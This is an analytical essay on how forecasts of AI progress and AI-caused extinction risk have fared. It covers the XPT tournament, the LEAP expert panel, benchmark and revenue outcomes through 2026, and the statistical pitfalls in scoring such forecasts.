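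Both groups put extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, an estimate that long records of past impacts and eruptions can guide. The experts were more pessimistic about risks that have no such record. Participants who gave AI a high chance of causing disaster tended to do the same for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Karger suggests that participants differ in how fragile they think the world is. Some may also believe that one risk increases another, for example that AI will make biological weapons easier to produce.

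### Four months of argument

In the first stage, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Even this modest convergence may not have come from persuasion. According to another comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts' median may have changed partly because the group did. News during those months may also have reassured some of them. The tournament had no comparison group that forecast without debating.

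The tournament's participants did not move closer together as they shared evidence, as people who reason carefully should. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers the explanation that when nobody will learn the answer for decades, people can look for evidence that supports what they already think without risking embarrassment. In line with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

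Participants also blamed the format. They debated in online comment threads, where a reply could take more than a week, and spread their attention over dozens of topics. Karger remembers exchanges in which an expert cited Ord's figures, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, and neither got any further. McCluskey thought the teams should have concentrated on a few real disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. But the Forecasting Research Institute later ran a longer debate with 22 people, confined to AI, and the two sides still disagreed widely at the end.

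### How the AI forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The largest surprises were in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
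|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These percentages appear to be the chance each group gave to a result at least as high, or as early, as the one that occurred. If so, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50% rather than 100%, because results should exceed that person's middle estimate about half the time. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was then hardly a miss, while the superforecasters' 2.3% on the Olympiad was a very bad one.

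To see whether bad luck could explain the averages, let s be the sum of a group's four probabilities. If the four questions were independent, the chance that a well-calibrated forecaster would end up with a sum of s or less is, for values of s up to 1,

s⁴ ÷ 24

The superforecasters' sum of 0.389 gives a chance of about 0.1%, and the experts' sum of 0.985 gives about 4%. These figures assume that the questions were independent, but they were far from it, since the same few language models produced most of the progress. If the general pace of AI had decided all four results together, the chances would equal the averages in the table, 9.7% and 24.6%. The true chances lie between these extremes. The superforecasters probably expected too little progress, but judging by these four results alone, the experts may just have been unlucky.

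Both groups also appear to have underestimated the cost of training AI. The median superforecaster predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million by 2024, and the median expert predicted $65 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, a leak had already put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $63 million by July 2023. In September 2024, Karger expected both medians to prove too low, the superforecasters' by more.

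### Too much optimism about climate technology

Both groups expected too much technological change on the climate questions, so we can't explain the AI misses by saying that forecasters always expect too little.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

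The experts were further from the truth on both. They had expected 60 times as much carbon capture as took place, and the superforecasters 32 times as much. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Shifting every technology forecast towards faster progress would therefore have improved the AI forecasts and made the climate forecasts worse. To combine the forecasts well, an analyst would have needed to know in advance which technology was about to advance quickly.

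### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Over the full set, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Karger had predicted a year earlier that the results would be "muddled", with each group ahead on some questions. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

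The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th. This agrees with ACE's findings and extends them to questions about technology and to horizons of two to three years. Taking the median did not prevent the AI misses, which most participants shared.

Individual forecasters beat neither a rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

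The many questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events favoured both rules. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply, and made up for it on other questions, so its good overall result is no reason to use it for AI. The success of trend extrapolation does support starting from the trend when a question concerns a measured quantity. Anyone who asks people to forecast such quantities should publish the extrapolated figure beside their answers, so that readers can tell whether the forecasters improved on it.

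### Short-run accuracy and views on extinction

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their median estimates of risk by 2100, but found no consistent pattern. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Consistent with this, when members of the public surveyed for the project were asked for percentages, their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'.

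A correlation near zero could mean that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated, or that the test was too weak to find a link. Measurement error is one reason for caution. An accuracy score based on few questions contains a lot of luck, which shrinks any correlation with it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. In ACE, a person's relative scores on any two questions had an average correlation of about 0.04. If the same were true here, reliability would be 0.61 for people who answered 38 questions and 0.38 for those who answered about 15. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as one between 0.19 and 0.23. With 169 people, an observed correlation above about 0.15 would usually be distinguishable from chance, so the test should have detected a true correlation of 0.3 but would probably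 have missed one of 0.15.

In practice the test was weaker than this. Superforecasters had been selected for past accuracy and the experts were nearly as good, so participants varied little in skill, which weakens any correlation with skill. The AI questions were also few and closely related. A participant's overall rank depended mostly on questions about hydrogen prices, weapons and other subjects with little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

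More questions of the same kind would not settle the dispute over AI risk, because outcomes can favour one side only if the two sides predicted different things. Karger and his co-authors compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-term forecasts were very similar. Even a perfect measure of accuracy could not have separated them. Karger explains that a slow trend and an exponential one look alike in their early stages, so people can agree about the next two years and still expect very different outcomes over the century.

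The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI's effect on the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. They were closer on when an advanced AI system would pass a long list of tests, with a median date of 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters expected AI to become very capable without transforming the economy so abruptly, but none of the 38 resolved questions tested that belief.

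### Do the superforecasters' low figures lose authority?

One interpretation is that the superforecasters' misses on AI discredit their low estimates of risk. Those estimates deserved attention because of the superforecasters' record, which came from forecasting world politics. On the closest thing to a test in the relevant subject, they did worse than the experts. Some had also based their views on premises that later looked weak. McCluskey reports that many suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and several teams argued that larger models might soon stop improving.

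The misses also weaken another argument for the low figures. Before any outcomes were available, the institute noticed that people who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though the second figure comes from only five people. Hadshar thought it plausible that these people were better forecasters in general, which would justify giving their estimates more weight. But superforecasters as a group were better than experts at predicting others' forecasts, and they turned out to be no more accurate than experts overall and less accurate on AI. Their advantage at predicting others' forecasts came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss their forecasts.

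The opposing interpretation is that a benchmark score is very little evidence about extinction risk, since a model can win a gold medal in mathematics without anyone losing control of it. The teams that gave low estimates had several arguments that don't depend on slow progress, so the Olympiad result doesn't affect them. These teams thought people would refuse to put AI in charge of critical systems, governments would regulate it, and an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places.

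A survey after the tournament helps to show how much estimates of extinction risk should change if AI progresses faster than expected. It asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Among the people who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters were wrong only about the timing of AI, correcting that mistake would raise their estimate about fourfold, but it would still be half of what the experts had said without assuming AGI by 2070. The comparison is rough, because the question that assumed AGI by 2070 did not specify the cause of extinction. If AGI arrived well before 2070, the risk might be higher still, because there would be less time for work on safety.

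*The Extinction Tournament* tries a different correction, based on how Metaculus forecasts changed after the release of ChatGPT. Between summer 2022 and July 2023, forecasters there raised their estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe from 6% to 15%. The same proportional change would raise the XPT superforecasters' estimate from about 2% to 5%. But when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most did not want to change their forecasts.

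The first interpretation is right that poor forecasts of AI progress are a reason to stop treating 0.38% as the more trustworthy figure because of who produced it. The second is right about how much to update, since those forecasts are not evidence that 3% is correct. The experts' lead on AI rests on a handful of related results, and climate specialists had been too optimistic about progress in their own field. As Karger stresses, the truth may also lie outside the range between the two groups' estimates, because nobody has shown that either group can estimate very small probabilities.

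Someone who has to use these forecasts can test a decision at both 0.38% and 3%. The dispute matters only if the decision changes, and in that case the right choice is uncertain. The two groups' priorities were in some cases closer than their forecasts suggest. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters ranked nuclear war first only when dividing a hypothetical $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

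### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Several of them test the disagreement about AI more directly than the benchmarks did.

- **Artificial general intelligence.** The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
- **The first advanced AI system.** Participants forecast the date on which the public would first know of one.
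- **Effects on the economy.** Questions cover the share of people in rich countries who work or are looking for work, US spending on computer research and development, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services.
- **Other risks.** Participants also forecast deaths from nuclear weapons and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, of which both groups expected about two.

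The question about Bostrom would provide strong evidence only if the answer is yes. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. After a no, someone who had trusted both groups equally would give the superforecasters' forecast a 52% chance of being the better one. The question also depends on one person's opinion, which makes it a strange measure of such a large change.

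The economic questions are probably the better test. They concern how much AI's capabilities will change the world, which is where the two groups began to disagree, and because those changes would be gradual, any outcome would provide some information. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction. This will be more useful than the 2025 comparison only if the worried and unworried participants gave different forecasts for 2030, since groups with similar forecasts can't be told apart by accuracy.

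## Scored forecasts of AI progress, 2025 and 2026

The XPT's next large group of questions comes due in 2030, but we can already check other AI forecasts made since the tournament. Many were far too low, especially on mathematics and company revenue. Others were close, and a few predicted too much change, so any explanation of the errors must also account for the accurate forecasts.

### How LEAP works

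The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Another 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, and awards prizes for accuracy and good written explanations.

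For an event, panel members give a probability. For a quantity such as a test score, they usually give three numbers, their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Someone who answers 23%, 31% and 41% thinks the score has a one-in-four chance of being below 23% and a one-in-four chance of being above 41%. If people are well calibrated, about half of results should fall between their outer two numbers.

The institute's "median expert" forecast is the median of the experts' 50th-percentile forecasts. It leaves out a lot of variation. Across LEAP's early questions, 51% of the spread in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty.

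### The forecasts and the results

Outside LEAP, the research group Epoch AI worked with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest to review forecasts that 421 people had made about 2025. AI Digest had found most of these people through its newsletter and social media. They were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, adds a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The last row of the table comes from Alexander.

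| Forecasters and date | Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Year AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | 2026 |
| AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
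| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (hacking competitions), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| AI Digest survey | Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |
| LEAP, summer 2025 | US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
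| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | About 41% |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% chance | Happened in 2026 |
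| LEAP experts, November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% by December 2025 |
| Superforecasters, 2025 or 2026 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Longest software task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 | 5% chance | Happened |

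(Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

LEAP's experts underestimated the 2025 FrontierMath result only modestly. It fell just below the median expert's 75th percentile of 41.3%, and so just inside the range that should contain half of all outcomes. Their longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. By September 2026 the best score had already passed the median expert's 75th percentiles for the end of 2027 (70%) and the end of 2030 (93%). Members of the public had expected even lower scores, with medians of 38% for 2027 and 50% for 2030.

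The AI Digest group forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right, although most of them had answered months before LEAP's experts. Their bullishness may have helped, though within the group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. The group may also have had a better starting figure. OpenAI had announced its o3 model with a score of 24%, while LEAP gave its experts the 19% that Epoch AI had measured in its own tests.

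The programming result was less dramatic than it looks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030, soon after the survey closed. A reader commented below the post that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those already solved. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, or eight problems in a set of that size, which is still far above anything the panel expected so soon.

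The question about software tasks uses a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times how long human experts need for various tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

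### Famous problems in mathematics

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

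Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). LEAP's wording, "solve or substantially assist in solving", covers that kind of collaboration.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part in the survey that included this question. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the seven problems had fallen in 25 years. If solutions arrive at a constant rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one within t years is

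1 − e^(−t/25)

The table compares this with the experts' medians, counting from September 2025.

| By the end of | Chance at the historical rate | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% |

The first two medians are close to what a forecaster would give by assuming that mathematics would continue at its old pace, with AI helping on whatever got solved. The experts may not have made this calculation, but their short-term forecasts allowed for little extra speed. The same problem with base rates came up in the training experiments, since the past frequency came from a period when AI could not contribute.

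Some forecasts were also low because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Several panel members thought this made a "yes" by 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible. The median of 10% therefore partly reflects the prize timetable and overstates the panel's doubts about the mathematics.

A quarter of the experts gave 3% or less for 2027, while the top tenth gave at least 44.5%. If the event happens, a forecast of 3% receives a penalty of 3.5 on the log score, and one of 44.5% receives 0.8. Todd had given 7% because, he says, he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthroughs. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the prediction "pure fantasy".

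### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total employment and economic output by 2026, and Todd, who agreed with them, reports that they were right. Forecasts for 2030 will be a harder test. The median LEAP expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from a fall of 4% to a rise of 5%.

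The AI Digest group overestimated how well models would do on a benchmark of fixing software problems, partly because companies were known to train for it. The group also expected about three times as many Americans to call technology the country's most important problem as did, perhaps because people who think about AI all day find it hard to imagine how little others think about it.

The group had mixed results on risk. OpenAI rates the dangers of its models on a scale from low to critical. The forecasters gave a 60% chance that its rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that its rating for model autonomy would do the same, and both rose. They gave only a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, but it did. Many had reasoned that models would struggle to invent a new kind of threat,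 which was one way to reach high. They also wrongly doubted that models could reach it the other way, by giving novices useful help in creating a threat.

Company leaders have often predicted faster AI progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks well-known predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and judged that only one had come true, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen because they drew attention are a small and unrepresentative sample. Some of the verdicts also depend on wording, since people can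 reasonably disagree about what counts as an agent joining the workforce.

Older scenarios were also more accurate about technology than about politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, then agents, and training runs that cost more than $100 million. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. AI propaganda grew less than he feared, and the internet did not split into separate ideological systems. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with others, has been roughly on track on technology. But in the scenario China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, whereas the real ones still compete with each other.

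Forecasters made the same kind of mixed errors before LEAP. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, published an analysis showing that participants in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged predictions from a 2016 survey "just right" overall, after reviewing when 352 AI scientists had expected AI to reach 32 milestones.

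### Todd's ranking of forecasters

Todd compared 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to eighteen months. He places *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

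Todd reports that three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given and that the other two greatly underestimated progress. One of those misses may be smaller than he suggests. He writes that he predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and was more bullish than most. But LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and its median expert predicted 31% for 2025. If Todd's 32% was also for 2025, he missed by 9 percentage points rather than more than 60.

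Todd's conclusion that most people expected too little seems right for capabilities and revenue. His ranking of the groups is less certain. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, including FrontierMath, so one group is unlikely to have been much less accurate than the other. Company leaders mostly made public statements of their own choosing, while the other groups answered set questions. Leaders can therefore avoid subjects on which they might be wrong, and a reviewer can choose which of their statements to remember. The Ledger and Todd reach different verdicts on the leaders partly because one counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss and the other counts it as nearly a success.

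Scoring forecasts before their deadlines creates a further bias. If someone predicts the highest score that AI will reach by the end of 2030, we can learn at any moment that the forecast was too low, but we have to wait until the end of 2030 to learn that it was too high. Suppose that, of twenty such forecasts, ten will prove too low and ten too high. Reviewers in 2026 might find that AI had already overtaken four of the low ones, but they could not yet identify any of the high ones, so they would report four underestimates and no overestimates.

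The safest remedy is to count only forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Of the nine forecasts for the end of 2025 in the main table, five were too low, two were about right and two were too high. They still lean towards underestimation, but much less than the full table does. Some of the open forecasts could still prove too high, including Todd's own median of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026.

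The timing problem does not excuse the largest misses. A calibrated panel should rarely see AI pass its 75th percentile for 2030 in 2026.

### Old trends and curved scales

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He also often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

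A forecaster who is unsure which of two trends will hold can sensibly predict a value between them, but that prediction will miss if either trend holds. If a capability doubles every eight months on the old trend and every four on the new, it will grow fourfold or sixteenfold in 16 months. The middle forecast, eightfold, will be wrong by a factor of two either way. In such cases, a range too narrow to include both trends is a bigger fault than the median.

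His other reason is that he treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. They usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while almost every problem is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest problems are left. Log odds, which ACE's researchers used to combine forecasts, straighten this curve. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log odds of success on a problem, about as much as the 0.81 added by going from 10% to 20%. Going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. A forecaster who sees a benchmark rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time is therefore assuming a sharp slowdown.

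FrontierMath offers a way to test this explanation. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, the figure LEAP's panel saw. That is a gain of 1.8 percentage points a month, or 0.31 a month in log odds (from −4.57 to −1.45). The table extends both trends at these constant rates.

| Date | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in log odds | Median expert | Result |
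|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 34% | 77% | 31% | 41% |
| September 2026 | 50% | 98% | not asked | 94% |
| End of 2027 | 77% | over 99% | 55% | 94% or more |

For 2025, both the experts' median and the result were close to the straight line in percentage points. An extrapolation in log odds would have been badly wrong that year, though nearly right nine months later. The choice of scale mattered most for the longer forecast, but it can't explain the experts' forecast of 55% for the end of 2027, which was far below even the straight line in points. They expected gains of about 12 points a year from 2025 to 2027, little more than half the pace they had just seen.

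Todd's account, in which experts expected a return to an older, slower trend, fits the forecasts better than the idea that they simply extended a straight line on the wrong scale. Many expected progress to slow, and their written reasons support this. One wrote that the fastest progress was over and that scores were nearing the flat end of the S-curve, although the best model had solved fewer than a fifth of the problems. Others thought that good mathematical training data would run out, that language models lacked the creativity for advanced mathematics, or that companies had little commercial reason to improve their models at it. Most of these arguments about AI turned out to be wrong.

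### Out-of-date figures

Some forecasts missed partly because they started from an outdated figure. The AI Digest survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion for combined annualised revenue, which relied on OpenAI's figure from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. Forecasting that amount would have closed less than a quarter of the gap between the median forecast and the result, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

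The wrong starting figure explains much more of the miss on work hours. LEAP told its panel that generative AI assisted about 2% of US work hours, based on an early version of an academic paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panel forecast 4% for the end of 2025, double the figure it had been given. The actual figure was 5.7%, only about 40% above 4.1%. The forecast was therefore too low even though the panel had expected faster growth than took place.

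AI also changes while a survey is open. The record on METR's measure doubled between the first and nineteenth days of LEAP's spring survey. Someone who answered on 20 April could not have used the new result, and a median that mixes early and late answers will not fully reflect it. Researchers could reduce this problem by publishing each answer's date, or by letting people revise their forecasts until the survey closes, as ACE's volunteers could.

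### Habits from geopolitics

LEAP's results mostly contradict the idea that superforecasters underestimated AI progress because they were used to expecting little change, having earned their title mostly on questions where the status quo held. If that were the cause, they should have expected much slower progress than AI experts, who never took part in those tournaments, and the untrained public should have done better than both. But the public expected the least progress on most questions. Superforecasters expected only slightly slower progress than experts overall, and by spring 2026 they expected faster progress on some of the central questions. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. LEAP also asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed, assuming that this happened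 before 2100. The superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

Superforecasters also seem willing to learn. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

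Caution can still lead a forecaster to predict slower progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panel member explains why he expected driverless cars to provide only 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, when the median expert said about 7%. He assumed that their share would double every year from LEAP's estimate of 0.27% at the end of 2024, which gave him forecasts of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He was extending an exponential trend rather than betting on the status quo, but he worried that an accident could bring a regulatory backlash and a year without growth. The question has not resolved, and his caution may prove right, since regulators' decisions are closer than test scores to what superforecasters have practised on.

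The habit of starting from base rates probably hurt forecasts on the Millennium Prize Problems, but experts and the public gave similar forecasts there too. Training in geopolitics can't be the main reason for an error that people without the training also made.

### Machines made the same mistake

Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, a few months before it happened. AI forecasters of the same kinds now match superforecasters on ordinary questions.

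Skilled human and AI forecasters were both wrong, so a lack of general forecasting skill is unlikely to explain the errors. The shared failure tells us little else, because the two groups are not independent. AI forecasters are trained on human writing, use the same news and often have access to prices on human prediction markets. If most published writers expect slow progress, a system that weighs their opinions carefully will forecast slow progress too.

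### Is AI an exception, or was this one long surprise?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere fail. There is some evidence that they do work elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, although some highly consequential areas showed a systematic bias. Forecasts can be well calibrated overall even if those in one field are far off. If 1% of the questions were about AI and forecasts on them were 20 percentage points too low, the average forecast across all questions would be only 0.2 points lower as a result.

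There are also reasons to expect AI to be different. Besides the trouble with base rates, its trends are steep, so a small error in the estimated growth rate soon becomes a large error in the forecast. And a forecaster who expects every technology to stall, having watched many do so, will usually be right but will badly misjudge one that keeps advancing.

Some of the experts Alexander spoke to think the misses need no special explanation. The argument for this view is that the misses are strongly correlated. The same few companies, using similar methods, raised scores in mathematics, programming and software engineering, and the better products brought in more revenue. By the formula for questions that resolve together, ten misses with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent ones. On this view, forecasters made one mistake, about how long the fast trend would last, and it affected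 many of their forecasts. Even excellent forecasters will sometimes be surprised, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty.

Counting years instead of questions gives a rough idea of how much evidence there is. If forecasters were equally likely to be too high or too low each year, independently of other years, the chance of five low years in a row would be 3%. Such a run would be fairly strong evidence of a lasting bias. But 2025 was a mixed year, since the AI Digest medians were close to the results on most benchmarks. If only four of the five years were clearly low, the record would not be unusual, because the chance of at least four low years in five is 19%.

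The sceptics are therefore right that a long list of misses is much weaker evidence than it looks, but the order of the misses is harder for them to explain. XPT forecasters had already greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, and by mid-2025 anyone on the LEAP panel could have known this. A single surprise should lead people to raise their forecasts or at least widen their ranges, yet the median expert still expected FrontierMath progress to slow by almost half. A year later, with that benchmark nearly exhausted, top forecasters gave a 5% chance to a Millennium Prize Problem being solved. Because forecasters repeated the error after seeing its results, it looks more like bias than bad luck.

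The bias seems to affect only some AI forecasts, mainly those of how quickly models master hard problems with checkable answers and how quickly customers pay for the results. On employment, public opinion and politics, forecasters were often right to expect little change, and the enthusiasts sometimes expected too much. Raising every AI forecast by the same amount would correct the errors about capabilities and revenue but add to those about employment, public opinion and politics. It could also make some benchmark forecasts too high. The AI Digest group, which expected rapid progress from the start, overshot on SWE-bench Verified, and a forecaster who had extended FrontierMath's early gains in log odds would have been 36 points too high at the end of 2025.

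## Forecasts of catastrophe that cannot yet be scored

Forecasters who underestimate a benchmark score usually find out within a year or two, but those who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 may never learn how good their estimates were. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for the missing outcome, such as other skilled people's forecasts or an early warning sign. They have also tested how far ahead anyone can forecast.

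### What the LEAP panel said in June 2026

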